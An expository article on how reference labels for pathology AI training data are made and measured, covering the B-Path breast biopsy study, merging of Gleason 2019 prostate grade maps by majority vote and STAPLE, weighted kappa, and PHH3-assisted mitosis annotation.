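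For each case the participants received one H&E glass slide, the woman's age and the type of biopsy. They used their own microscopes and had no time limit, but they could not order another stain or ask a colleague. The researchers supplied no definitions of the categories and asked everyone to diagnose as they would at work. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from participants defining the categories differently, and a shared data dictionary like PathLAKE's could reduce it.

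Only six of the 115 pathologists had completed a fellowship in breast pathology, and breast tissue made up less than a tenth of the caseload for about half the group.

### How three experts made the reference

The panel used a modified Delphi procedure. In the classical version, experts answer a question separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one prominent member to sway the rest. In the B-Path version, each member first read every case without knowing the original diagnosis or the other members' readings. The panel then met for four full days of face-to-face discussion instead of revising anonymously. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, report that the panel reviewed 336 cases in preparation for the study.

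The three panel members were unanimous on 180 of the 240 test cases, or 75%, and settled the other 60 by discussion. The table compares their 720 first readings with the labels they finally agreed on.

| Final label | First reading: benign | First reading: atypia | First reading: DCIS | First reading: invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 197 | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Atypia | 18 | 173 | 25 | 0 |
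| DCIS | 2 | 2 | 213 | 2 |
| Invasive carcinoma | 0 | 0 | 2 | 67 |

The first reading matched the final label 650 times, so pₒ = 650 / 720 = 0.903. With pₑ = 0.282, kappa is (0.903 − 0.282) / (1 − 0.282) = 0.86, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale.

This figure is biased in the panel's favour, because each member helped to make the label that their own first reading is compared with. If three annotators labelled slides by tossing coins, any two would agree half the time, for a kappa of 0. But each would match their majority vote, used as the reference, 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.50.

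The published counts allow a fairer estimate of how often panel members agreed with each other. If the panel left its 180 unanimous diagnoses unchanged, all 70 readings that differed from the final label belong to the 60 discussed cases. Each of those cases has at least one such reading, so at most ten can have more than one. In at least 50 of the 60, therefore, two members had already chosen the final label. On this assumption, two panel members agreed on 82 to 83% of slides on average, and Fleiss's kappa was between 0.75 and 0.77. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation*, found that two participants reading the same slide agreed 70.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. The panel members were more consistent than the participants, but less consistent than 0.86 suggests.

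Discussion also moved 43 of the panel's first readings into atypia and only 17 out of it. Atypia lies between benign tissue and DCIS, so it is a natural compromise when members lean in opposite directions, though the counts don't show how often that happened. For each case, the panel also chose the slide that best represented its diagnosis, which probably made the test easier for participants who shared the panel's criteria.

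### Where the participants disagreed with the panel

Participants gave the panel's label in 5,194 of 6,900 readings (75.3%), with a kappa of 0.66. Choosing a more severe category than the panel counted as overinterpretation, and choosing a milder one counted as underinterpretation.

| Panel's label | Participants agreed | Overinterpreted | Underinterpreted | Panel's own first readings that matched |
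|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – | 91% |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% | 80% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% | 97% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% | 97% |
| All cases | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 90.3% |

Most of the disagreement with the panel was over atypia. On one slide that the panel labelled atypia, 13 of 27 participants agreed, nine called the tissue benign and five called it DCIS. The disagreement arose partly because participants used the category less often, in 19% of their readings compared with 30% of the panel's labels. Agresti called this kind of difference bias. A shift in cut-offs would remove some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because participants erred in both directions.

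Agreement with the panel rose with the number of breast cases a pathologist read each week, from 72% for those with fewer than five to 80% for those with at least 20. Pathologists whose main post was academic agreed with the panel 81% of the time, compared with 74% for those without an academic affiliation. Agreement was 78% in practices with at least ten pathologists and 74% in smaller ones. Elmore and colleagues found that all three characteristics remained statistically significant when analysed together, but called the effects small. Choosing annotators by these characteristics would have raised agreement by a few points, and most of the disagreement would have remained.

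Some pathologists objected that the test had taken away their usual safeguards. In *CAP Today*, Titus (2015) quotes the breast pathologist Jean Simpson, who argued that pathologists frequently know when a case is difficult and show it to a colleague. The data partly support Simpson. Participants wanted a second opinion on 2,451 readings, and they agreed with the panel on 63% of those and 82% of the rest. But because there were more readings in the second group, it produced nearly half of all disagreements with the panel. A platform that sends an arbiter only the slides its annotators flag would miss these disagreements.

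### Seventeen disputed labels

Elmore and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on using the panel's diagnoses as the reference. In 17 cases, the three panel members had initially disagreed and their final label differed from the participants' most frequent diagnosis. These were 7% of all cases and 28% of those the panel had to discuss. The results changed little when the researchers used the participants' most frequent diagnosis as the reference for these cases, or when they left these cases out.

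Overall agreement changed little because the 17 slides make up only 7% of the 240 cases. Suppose that on each of the 17, 60% of participants made the most common diagnosis and 30% made the panel's. Using the most common diagnosis as the reference would raise agreement by 30 percentage points on those slides, but by only about two points overall. The small overall change is therefore no evidence that the panel was right about the 17. A developer training a model on these cases would still have to choose between two labels for each of those slides.

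The check also left out any slides on which three experts independently chose one label and most participants chose another, because the reanalysis kept the panel's label when the panel had been unanimous. These may be the most informative conflicts, since either at least one group shares a mistake or the two define the category differently. An annotation project that has both expert and ordinary labels should list such slides separately and examine them first, because agreement within each group would not reveal them.

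### Training on the panel's label or the majority's

One invasive case was mostly DCIS, with a tiny spot where the cancer had begun to invade. Two of the three panel members missed the spot at first, so a majority vote of their first readings would have recorded DCIS. Instead, the panel met and confirmed the invasion.

Pathologists who saw more breast tissue agreed with the panel more often. This also favours the panel, because they would have no obvious reason to do so if its criteria were eccentric. However, the panel members were internationally known for teaching breast pathology as well as for research, so busier pathologists may partly have learned the panel's habits.

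A majority vote averages out personal leanings, which specialists have too. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine breast pathologists independently graded about 420 slides, and some tended to give lower grades and others higher ones. But the three members of a panel can share a leaning, and discussion will not reveal it if they do. Kenneth Bloom, a pathologist whom Titus interviewed, described the choice between atypia and DCIS in borderline cases as a "school of thought" that pathologists pick up from their mentors.

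Elmore and colleagues estimated how much voting helps by combining the existing readings into every possible ordered group of three participants, more than five million in all. Each group's label was the one that at least two members had chosen, or the middle one if all three differed. Disagreement with the panel fell from 24.7% for single readers to 18.1% for groups of three, and to 14.3% when all three readers handled at least ten breast cases a week. For atypia, disagreement stayed above 34% under every arrangement they tried.

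If participants had disagreed with the panel independently of one another, and every slide with the same panel label had been equally hard, the rates in the table of participants' readings would imply about 14% disagreement with the panel after a three-person vote. The actual figure was 18.1%, so disagreements with the panel clustered on particular slides, and adding more voters from the same population wouldn't correct them. On those slides, participants may have shared a mistake, the panel may have made one, or the tissue may lie on a boundary where neither label is clearly right.

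Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that there is no evidence that the panel's labels predict patients' outcomes better than the participants' labels do. Outcomes are hard to use as a check on the labels, because the biopsy itself may remove the lesion and treatment changes what happens next. In a later exercise, reported in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, thirteen British and Irish experts read ten difficult breast biopsies on a web viewer and discussed them at two online meetings. Further tissue from all ten women had been benign, and their next annual mammograms were normal. These results could mean that the women never had atypia or that the first biopsy removed it all.

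The choice between the panel's labels and the majority's has to depend on the model's purpose. A tool that offers pathologists a specialist's second opinion should be trained on the panel's labels, because the panel's members had more experience and could point out what others had missed. A tool that predicts what an ordinary laboratory would report should be trained on the majority's labels, so that it also learns the majority's tendency to diagnose atypia sparingly. On borderline slides, a single label from either source leaves out the uncertainty. The B-Path researchers wrote, as quoted in The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, that "there is not always a 'right' or 'wrong' diagnosis". For the slide on which 27 participants split three ways, a project could store the proportions (33% benign, 48% atypia and 19% DCIS) next to the panel's verdict,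 and let the developer decide which to use.

### What happens at ordinary prevalence

Newspapers and broadcasters took 75.3% as the overall accuracy of breast pathology. Donald Weaver, a co-author of the study, objected in *Breast pathology study*, a letter to *CAP Today*. He explained that anyone estimating overall accuracy must first correct the figures for how common each diagnosis is.

The B-Path researchers published that correction in 2016. They combined the participants' error rates with the mix of diagnoses among American women aged 50 to 59 who have a biopsy after screening. According to The ASCO Post, they estimated that the panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses, and that 4.6% would be overinterpretations and 3.2% underinterpretations. The estimated agreement is higher than 75.3% because most biopsies are benign, and pathologists usually recognise benign tissue.

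The correction works in the opposite direction for a rare category. Participants chose atypia in about 10% of their readings of benign slides, and in practice benign biopsies far outnumber those with atypia. The researchers estimated that the panel would confirm only 38% of atypia diagnoses and downgrade 54% to benign, compared with confirming 70% of DCIS diagnoses.

These estimates assume one slide per case and no second opinion, so disagreement in real hospitals may be lower. But many annotation projects work under the same conditions. If a project gave each ordinary biopsy to one annotator, and its annotators resembled the B-Path participants, experts would confirm 92% of its labels overall but reject most of the atypia labels that a model would learn from.

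### Glass slides and digital images

All these readings came from glass slides, whereas annotators on a platform see only digital images. The researchers randomly assigned half of the pathologists who joined the study to read the same cases on screen. *A Randomized Study Comparing Digital Imaging to Traditional Glass Slide Microscopy* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2017) compared the 115 who finished on glass with the 93 who finished on screen. The digital group used an online viewer on their own computers and could zoom and pan, as annotators can on a platform.

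They agreed with the panel on 70.7% of readings, nearly five percentage points below the glass group. The gap appeared in every category, though for atypia it could be due to chance.

| Panel's label | Glass | Digital |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 82% |
| Atypia | 48% | 43% |
| DCIS | 84% | 79% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | 93% |

The panel had made its labels from glass slides, which may have given the glass group an advantage. About 19 months later, its members read all the cases again on screen and agreed on a second set of labels. The glass group still did better against these labels, but by only two to three points. Part of the apparent loss from digital reading therefore depended on how the panel had viewed the slides. Developers face the same mismatch when they train a model on scans but take the labels from glass-slide diagnoses.

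After at least nine months, 172 of the pathologists read their cases again, without being told they had seen them before. They repeated their own diagnosis on 79% of slides if they used glass both times, 77% if they changed format and 73% if they used digital images both times. Pathologists who used glass both times therefore disagreed with themselves on 21% of slides, while two different participants disagreed on about 30%. Much of the inconsistency that looks like a difference between people would remain if one person labelled everything. For atypia, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis on between 56 and 62% of slides, whatever the format.

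Inexperience may explain some of the digital group's lower accuracy. About half the group had used digital slides at work, mostly for conferences and teaching. Those with experience did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance. The digital group also rated more cases as challenging (38.5% of readings, compared with 30% on glass). But accuracy did not improve over the 60 cases, so a short warm-up on a platform may not be enough. The study did not standardise the monitors, and the scanner it used is no longer sold.

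Later studies have produced more favourable results. *Use of AI Histopathology in Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, a 2025 review, cites comparisons in which digital and glass diagnoses of breast tissue matched in 96 to 99.6% of cases. In one, three pathologists reached 98.8% after a training course. These figures suggest that trained pathologists can work safely on screen, but they don't contradict the B-Path result for atypia, because atypia is too rare among biopsies to affect the overall rate much. Elmore and colleagues estimated that, at ordinary prevalence, the panel would confirm 28% of atypia diagnoses made on screen, ten points fewer than on glass. A platform that collects labels for atypia needs to test its annotators on a set with enough atypia cases to measure how often their atypia diagnoses are confirmed.

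## Prostate cancer grades from several pathologists in the Gleason 2019 challenge

The B-Path participants gave each slide one diagnosis. A prostate tumour often contains several grades in the same piece of tissue, so annotators preparing training data draw a map of where each grade lies. Their maps then have to be merged into a reference standard. The organisers of the Gleason 2019 challenge, a competition for AI developers, released each pathologist's own maps, so outsiders could study how merging changes them.

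Gleason grading sorts prostate cancer by the shape of its glands. In pattern 3 the glands are separate and well formed, in pattern 4 they fuse or form poorly, and in pattern 5 they have mostly disappeared. Pathologists now rarely use patterns 1 and 2. The Gleason score adds the most common pattern to the second most common, so a tumour that is mostly pattern 4 with some pattern 3 scores 4 + 3 = 7. Current practice converts the score to one of five grade groups: scores up to 6 are group 1, 3 + 4 is group 2, 4 + 3 is group 3, 8 is group 4, and 9 and 10 are group 5. Flach, Willemse and colleagues (2021) explain in *Significant Inter- and Intralaboratory Variation in Gleason Grading of Prostate Cancer* that the boundary between groups 1 and 2 is important because doctors consider patients in group 1 for active surveillance (regular checks instead of treatment), while guidelines favour treatment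 for the higher groups.

### The same disagreements under three kappas

Because the patterns are ordered, agreement should be measured with weighted kappa. Suppose two pathologists label the same 100 regions of tissue, and each labels 25 as benign and 25 as each of patterns 3, 4 and 5. They agree on 70 regions. The table gives two versions of the other 30. In the first, every disagreement is between neighbouring categories. In the second, 20 disagreements are between patterns 3 and 4, and 10 are between benign and pattern 5.

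| | Neighbouring categories only | Ten benign–pattern 5 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Average distance between labels, in steps | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Average squared distance | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.88 | 0.56 |

Chance alone would put the labels 1.25 steps apart on average, with an average squared distance of 2.5. Linear kappa in the left-hand column is therefore 1 − 0.30 / 1.25 = 0.76, and quadratic kappa is 1 − 0.30 / 2.5 = 0.88.

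Unweighted kappa is the same in both columns, even though a patient would be much better off with a pathologist from the left column. Quadratic kappa clearly differs between them. By convention, both kinds of weight count the step from benign to pattern 3 as equal to the step from pattern 3 to pattern 4, but a doctor might well think the first step matters more.

### Six pathologists and 1,171 maps

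The images came from a Vancouver collection of 333 tissue cores from 231 men whose prostates had been surgically removed, according to *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Evaluate Performance of a Classifier* (Nir, Karimi and colleagues, 2019). A core is a small cylinder of tissue, and laboratories mount slices of many cores side by side on one slide, called a tissue microarray. Six pathologists with between 1 and 27 years of experience in prostate grading annotated the cores independently. Four of them annotated every core, and the other two annotated 191 and 92.

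Gleason 2019 Challenge (2019), the organisers' website, lists two tasks for the entrants' models: predicting the grade of each pixel and the Gleason score of each core. The challenge scored each test image by adding Cohen's kappa to the average of two F1 scores, one weighting each class equally and the other pooling all pixels. The kappa was unweighted, so it penalised all confusions equally. One entrant's model mistook 3.00% of benign pixels for pattern 5 and only 0.07% for pattern 3, and a weighted kappa would have penalised the first error much more heavily.

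The public training set has 244 cores with three to six maps each, for a total of 1,171 maps. *Processing multi-expert annotations in digital pathology* (Foucart, Debeir and Decaestecker, 2021) reported obvious mistakes in 185 of them, about one in six. The pathologist had not quite closed an outline, so the software recorded the gland inside as background. Most of the faulty maps came from the same person. Another team had already noticed the problem and corrected the maps by hand, but Foucart and colleagues found no other publication that mentioned it. Nobody outside the challenge could check the test set, because the organisers had not released its maps.

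These faults would have counted as disagreement about cancer in an agreement statistic, even though the pathologist had recognised and graded the gland. If the organisers had published only merged maps, outsiders would have had little chance of finding the cause.

Foucart and colleagues removed the faulty maps and measured how well the pathologists agreed on each core. The challenge had not clearly specified how to turn a map into a Gleason score, so they tried two rules. Pixel counting adds the two patterns that cover the most pixels. The half-area rule ignores the second pattern if it covers less than half the area of the first. A core with 60% pattern 4 and 25% pattern 3 scores 4 + 3 = 7 (group 3) by pixel counting and 4 + 4 = 8 (group 4) by the half-area rule.

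Each pathologist's average unweighted kappa with the others on grade groups was between 0.24 and 0.36 with pixel counting, and between 0.38 and 0.54 with the half-area rule. The annotations were the same in both cases, but the half-area rule gave higher agreement because it ignored small patches on which the pathologists differed. Foucart and colleagues caution that the rule probably suits algorithms, which have noisy output, better than pathologists, who can take a small area into account.

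Pathologists 2 and 6 agreed perfectly on grade groups under the half-area rule, but they had only four usable maps in common. Pathologist 1 agreed least with the others on average, and at least one research team had used that person's maps as its only reference.

### How a majority vote and STAPLE merge maps

The simplest way to merge maps is to hold a vote at every pixel.

1. Lay the maps over one another and count the labels at each pixel.
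2. Give the pixel its most frequent label, using a fixed rule for ties, which are common with four or six maps.
3. Calculate the core's score from the merged map.

If one annotator needs more evidence than the rest before marking pattern 4, the others outvote that annotator wherever most of them mark it. But where the others are evenly split, the strict annotator's vote decides against pattern 4. The merged area of pattern 4 is therefore somewhat smaller than it would be without that annotator.

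The challenge organisers used a different method, STAPLE, which Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004), in *Simultaneous truth and performance level estimation (STAPLE)*, introduced for medical images. It works like the Dawid–Skene method, with pixels in place of slides. For pattern 4 against everything else, the steps are:

1. Assume that every annotator is very reliable, with for example 99% sensitivity (the share of true pattern 4 that they mark) and 99% specificity (the share of everything else that they leave unmarked).
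2. At each pixel, start from the odds of pattern 4 across all the maps. For each annotator who marked the pixel, multiply the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For each who did not, multiply by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.
3. Turn the odds into probabilities, and use them to re-estimate every annotator's sensitivity and specificity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then label a pixel pattern 4 if its probability is at least 50%.

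On a core that is half pattern 4, STAPLE might estimate 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity for each of four ordinary annotators, and 60% and 99% for a strict one. An ordinary annotator's mark then multiplies the odds that a pixel is pattern 4 by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, and a blank divides them by 9.5. The strict annotator's mark multiplies them by 60, but a blank divides them by only 2.5. If two ordinary annotators mark a pixel and the other three people leave it blank, a majority vote rejects pattern 4. STAPLE starts from even odds, because half the core is pattern 4, and reaches 18 × 18 / (9.5 × 9.5 × 2.5), or about 1.4 to one, so it accepts pattern 4.

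With several grades, STAPLE can also correct for an annotator who always marks one grade above the others. After a few rounds, it treats that person's "4" as evidence for pattern 3, whereas a majority vote would still count it as pattern 4. The documentation of ITK, an open-source library for image analysis, describes STAPLE as averaging that accounts for experts' systematic biases. But as with the cervical slides, the method can measure bias only against the other annotators, so it will discount a strict annotator who is right.

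### When STAPLE stops weighing annotators

In practice, STAPLE may hardly use its estimates of each annotator's reliability. Van Leemput and Sabuncu showed algebraically in *A Cautionary Analysis of STAPLE Using Direct Inference of Segmentation Truth* (2014) that when there are many annotators, or large areas on which everyone agrees, the method amounts to counting how many annotators marked each pixel, regardless of who they are, and applying one cut-off to the whole image.

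The experiments used outlines of brain structures that software had transferred from other people's scans, and treated each outline as the work of a separate annotator. With five outlines and STAPLE applied to the whole image, the result was almost identical to labelling every pixel that fell inside at least two of them. With 37 outlines, the cut-off that best matched STAPLE's result averaged only 14% of the outlines.

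In STAPLE, two marks can outweigh three blanks because unmarked background raises the annotators' estimated specificity. If 95% of an image is plain background that nobody marks, everyone's specificity looks nearly perfect, say 99.9%. With 90% sensitivity, each mark then multiplies the odds by 900, while each blank divides them by only about ten. Two marks and three blanks turn starting odds of one to 19 into about 43 to one in favour. STAPLE therefore favours the annotators who mark more, and its result can go against a strict majority.

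Leaving out the areas of full agreement prevents this effect when annotators are few, but with five outlines, the iterations then failed to reach the model's best solution in 55% of cases. Van Leemput and Sabuncu got better results by adding the assumption that annotators do better than chance, though even then a different starting point led to a better solution in 23% of cases. The Gleason 2019 cores have three to six maps each.

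*When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (Renjie He, 2026) compared the methods on simulated images with a known truth. When the target structure filled 5% of the image, the pixel-level F1 score, which measures overlap with the truth, was 0.84 for majority voting and 0.28 for STAPLE. When it filled 0.5%, the scores were 0.56 and 0.05. The paper recommends majority voting as the default for up to ten annotators, particularly for small structures. A small focus of pattern 5 in a core is one such structure, and missing it can change the Gleason score.

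*Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024) used STAPLE to merge the pathologists' maps of Gleason 2019 cores. Nineteen of the merged maps matched no meaningful biological pattern, for example because the areas were too small or fragmented, even though the individual pathologists' maps of those cores made sense.

### What the choice of reference does to a score

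Foucart and colleagues tested the effect of merging on the pathologists, not on the submitted algorithms. They merged the usable maps in several ways, converted all the maps to grade groups with the half-area rule, and calculated each pathologist's unweighted kappa with the merged reference. For the last two columns, they left a pathologist's own maps out of the reference before scoring that pathologist.

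| Pathologist | Usable maps | STAPLE | Majority vote | STAPLE, own maps left out | Majority vote, own maps left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 186 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 235 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 244 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

An algorithm that reproduced pathologist 5's maps exactly would score 0.71 against the STAPLE reference and 0.78 against the majority vote. The two references had a kappa of only 0.85 with each other, although both came from the same set of maps.

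Pathologists compare better with an algorithm when their own maps help to form the reference. The B-Path panel had the same advantage when its members' first readings were compared with labels they had helped to make. An algorithm with a kappa of 0.60 with the STAPLE reference would appear worse than four of the six pathologists if their own maps helped to form the reference, but better than five of them if not, and its developer could report either result.

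Merging can also produce a score that no pathologist gave. On one core, four pathologists' maps scored 6, 6, 8 and 2 under the half-area rule, and both merged maps scored 4. Foucart and colleagues found that where STAPLE differed from voting, its score was more likely to be a compromise of this kind. They recommend that organisers publish the individual maps, the merged maps and the exact scoring rules, and compare algorithms with each expert as well as with the consensus.

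### A panel's grade instead of a merged map

Other prostate datasets avoid merging by asking a panel for one grade per biopsy. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes a 2020 study by Bulten and colleagues in which three expert uropathologists agreed on reference grades for 100 biopsies. Thirteen other pathologists and two trainees, from 14 laboratories in ten countries, then graded the same biopsies. Their median quadratic kappa with the panel was 0.82, compared with 0.85 for a deep learning system.

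These figures mostly can't be compared with those from Gleason 2019, though they look far better. Bulten and colleagues used quadratic weights and Foucart and colleagues used none, and in the worked example that choice alone accounted for the difference between 0.88 and 0.60. The tissue and the task also differed, since one group graded whole biopsies and the other drew maps that a rule converted to grades. The panel design does have an advantage, because the 15 readers had no part in setting the reference.

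A panel grade doesn't show where in the biopsy the cancer lies. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (2022) describes the much larger PANDA challenge, which used 10,616 biopsies. Researchers later produced *PANDA-PLUS*, a set of 546 PANDA images with improved pixel-level annotations, partly because grades for whole slides may introduce noise.

### Steady differences in strictness

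If graders differed only at random, their high and low grades would cancel out over many cases. Flach and colleagues tested this with 38,321 biopsy reports from three years of ordinary practice at 40 Dutch laboratories. They calculated the share of cancers that each laboratory placed in grade group 1. The national average was 34.1%, and a laboratory with the median number of cases, 664, should by chance fall between about 30 and 38%. The actual shares ranged from 19.7 to 44.3%. Chance alone would put about two laboratories outside the limits for their size, but 26 were outside them.

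Laboratories see different patients, so Flach and colleagues adjusted a subset of 10,294 reports for age, year of diagnosis, the number of samples taken, the number containing cancer, and the level of prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker. After adjustment, the gap between the highest and lowest laboratories grew from 17.7 to 20.8 percentage points. They could not adjust for some factors, such as tumour volume, but differences between patients seem unlikely to explain most of the variation.

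Shares also varied significantly between pathologists within the same laboratory in 15 of the 21 laboratories where this analysis was possible. In one laboratory, they ranged from 21.6% to 67.5%. Some pathologists had as few as 20 cases, so the extremes partly reflect chance.

Graders can also share a tendency to grade too low or too high relative to experts. In a study by Egevad and colleagues, described in the evidence review, 73 pathologists and 12 trainees graded cases that experts had graded by consensus. They gave a lower grade than the experts in 22.5% of readings and a higher one in 7.0%, so about three quarters of their disagreements were toward a lower grade. The mix of cases may explain some of this, because when the experts put a cancer in group 5, the highest, a reader can't grade it higher.

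The Gleason 2019 pathologists all worked in or around Vancouver. If they shared a local habit, like those the Dutch laboratories appear to have, it would be in all six sets of maps and in every reference merged from them.

A weighted kappa may barely reflect even a large difference in strictness between two graders. For example, if pathologist A places 100 cancers evenly in grade groups 1 to 4 and pathologist B places each cancer one group higher, they don't agree on the grade of any cancer.

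| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.23 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.33 |
| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.71 |

With quadratic weights, agreement between two people who never chose the same grade is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. For a constant gap of b steps, the formula reduces to

quadratic κ = 2V / (2V + b²)

where V is the variance of either person's grades. Here V is 1.25 and b is 1, so kappa is 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71. As with the ICC, a wider range of cases would push the figure higher still.

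In Agresti's terms, A and B distinguish the grades perfectly and differ only in bias. Comparing how often each of them uses each grade would be enough to reveal the difference. It matters for patients because A's grades would make 25 of the 100 patients candidates for surveillance, while B's would make none.

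## Mitotic figure labels made with and without a marker stain

The Vancouver pathologists may have shared a grading habit that no one could have detected from their maps. Labels for dividing cells are easier to check independently of the annotators, because a second stain can mark those cells chemically.

A mitotic figure is a cell that looks under the microscope as if it is dividing. *Mitosis Counting in Breast Cancer* (Veta, van Diest and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a dark object with hairy extensions of nuclear material and no membrane around the nucleus. As a cell divides, its chromosomes condense (prophase), go through a transitional stage (prometaphase), line up across the middle of the cell (metaphase) and separate (anaphase), and then two new nuclei form (telophase).

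Pathologists count mitotic figures because tumours with many dividing cells tend to be more aggressive. They count them in about 2 mm² of tissue, usually where the figures seem densest. In the breast cancer scheme that Veta and colleagues used, up to 6 figures gives a score of 1, 7 to 12 a score of 2, and more than 12 a score of 3. The score contributes to the tumour's grade, so one extra cell can affect the choice of treatment.

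Agreement on single cells is low in H&E. *Mitosis domain generalization in histopathology images* (2022) attributes this mainly to "imposters", structures that resemble mitotic figures. These can be dying cells, inflammatory cells or other dark nuclei. Mitotic figures are also small and often rare, so annotators overlook some. In *Validation of mitotic cell quantification via microscopy and multiple whole-slide scanners*, five observers using a microscope marked 95 candidate cells between them. All five marked 29 of these, but 28 were marked by only one observer.

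### The same count from different cells

Veta and colleagues had three experienced breast pathologists count mitotic figures in digital slides of 100 tumours. Quadratic kappa on the three-step score was between 0.79 and 0.89 for each pair. All three pathologists recorded the locations of their marks for 84 of the tumours. In these, pathologist 1 marked 783 cells and pathologist 3 marked 774, but only 446 cells were marked by both. Their totals were close because each marked a similar number of cells that the other did not (337 and 328). F1 was 0.57 for this pair and 0.67 for the best pair. Most of this disagreement is not visible in the score, but it affects the training of a detection model, which learns from labels on individual cells.

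Veta and colleagues treated two marks as the same cell if their centres were within 7.5 micrometres of each other, about the width of a mitotic figure, and later challenges have used the same distance. PathLAKE's limit was 3 micrometres, so its F1 scores would not be directly comparable with scores based on the 7.5-micrometre limit.

Cohen's kappa, unlike F1, requires a count of the places that both pathologists left unmarked, and there is no natural unit for counting them. The unit could be every nucleus in the region, only the suspicious nuclei, or the squares of a grid. The table shows how three guesses at this count would affect kappa for pathologists 1 and 3.

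| Agreed absences | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68% | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 10,000 | 94% | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 99% | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Kappa approaches F1 as the number of absences grows. With a matched marks, b and c unmatched marks, and d agreed absences,

κ = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is very large, the terms without it hardly matter, and the formula reduces to 2a / (2a + b + c), which is F1. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, explain that F1 equals the proportion of positive agreement. An F1 of 0.57 means that if someone picks one of the two pathologists' marks at random, there is a 57% chance that the other pathologist marked that cell too.

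F1 does not correct for chance, but marks placed at random would almost never match. If one annotator marks ten cells in 2 mm², a random point has about a 0.1% chance of falling within 7.5 micrometres of one of them. Chance matches are more likely in practice because annotators choose among a limited number of dark nuclei.

Kappa becomes usable again when every annotator classifies every cell on a shared list of candidates. Its value then depends partly on how many of those cells only resemble mitotic figures.

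### Thirteen pathologists label the same tissue twice

Phosphohistone H3 (PHH3) is a form of a DNA-packing protein that is abundant in dividing cells, and an antibody against it turns those cells brown. A laboratory can scan a slide stained with H&E, wash out the stain, apply the antibody to the same tissue and scan it again. Software then aligns the two images cell by cell.

Ganz, Marzahl and colleagues (2024), in *Information mismatch in PHH3-assisted mitosis annotation leads to interpretation shifts*, used this technique to test how the marker affects labels. On a web platform, 13 pathology experts marked mitotic figures in 20 regions of human and canine tumours, each 2.37 mm². They first worked from H&E alone. After a four-week break, they labelled the same regions again, reordered and renamed, and could now lay the PHH3 image over the H&E image at any transparency.

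In the second phase, the pathologists recorded whether they could recognise each figure in H&E, in PHH3 or in both. Ganz and colleagues left out the figures recognisable only in PHH3, so every mark they analysed was on a cell that a pathologist considered recognisable in H&E.

They compared each pathologist with the consensus of the other 12, which contained every cell that at least six of them marked. This avoids the advantage B-Path panel members had from helping to set their own reference. In the table, precision is the share of a pathologist's marks that were in the consensus, and recall is the share of consensus figures that the pathologist marked.

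| | H&E alone | H&E with PHH3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Average precision of a pathologist | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Average recall of a pathologist | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Marks per pathologist per region | 20.5 | 29.0 |
| Cells with marks from at least six pathologists | 252 | 549 |
| ICC for counts | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With H&E alone, pathologists marked an average of about 20 cells per region, but only about 13 cells per region were marked by six pathologists. With the marker stain, the numbers were 29 and 27.

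The ICC of 0.90 for H&E measures the reliability of the average count of all 13 pathologists. A single pathologist's count would have an ICC of only about 0.4 with H&E alone and 0.9 with PHH3. *Comparative Analysis of Conventional and Digital Microscopy for Counting Mitotic Figures* reports an ICC of 0.904 for three observers who counted figures in 90 skin tumours from dogs and cats. The test statistic printed beside it shows that this is also the reliability of an average, and the ICC for one observer would be about 0.76.

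Ganz and colleagues also varied the number of pathologists required for a consensus, and agreement remained higher with PHH3. When they raised the requirement from two to seven, detection models scored worse against the H&E consensus, because many figures that some pathologists had overlooked dropped out of the reference. Scores against the PHH3-assisted consensus barely changed. If each of 12 pathologists has a 60% chance of noticing a figure, at least two will almost certainly mark it, but the chance that at least seven do is only 67%. If each has a 90% chance, at least seven will mark it over 99.9% of the time.

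Some of the improvement may be due to practice and shared instruction rather than the stain, because everyone worked from H&E first and the pathologists received online training just before the second phase.

### Cells that only the marker reveals

When pathologists could see PHH3 as well as H&E, 308 new cells reached the threshold of six pathologists, and 11 cells that had met it with H&E alone fell below it. Ganz and colleagues had three board-certified pathologists judge the 308 cells from H&E alone, mixed with imposters so that the three could not assume every cell had stained brown. Imposters made up a third of all the cells shown. At least two of the three judged 172 of the 308 cells (56%) unrecognisable as mitotic figures, although at least six pathologists had marked each of those cells as recognisable in H&E when they could also see the marker.

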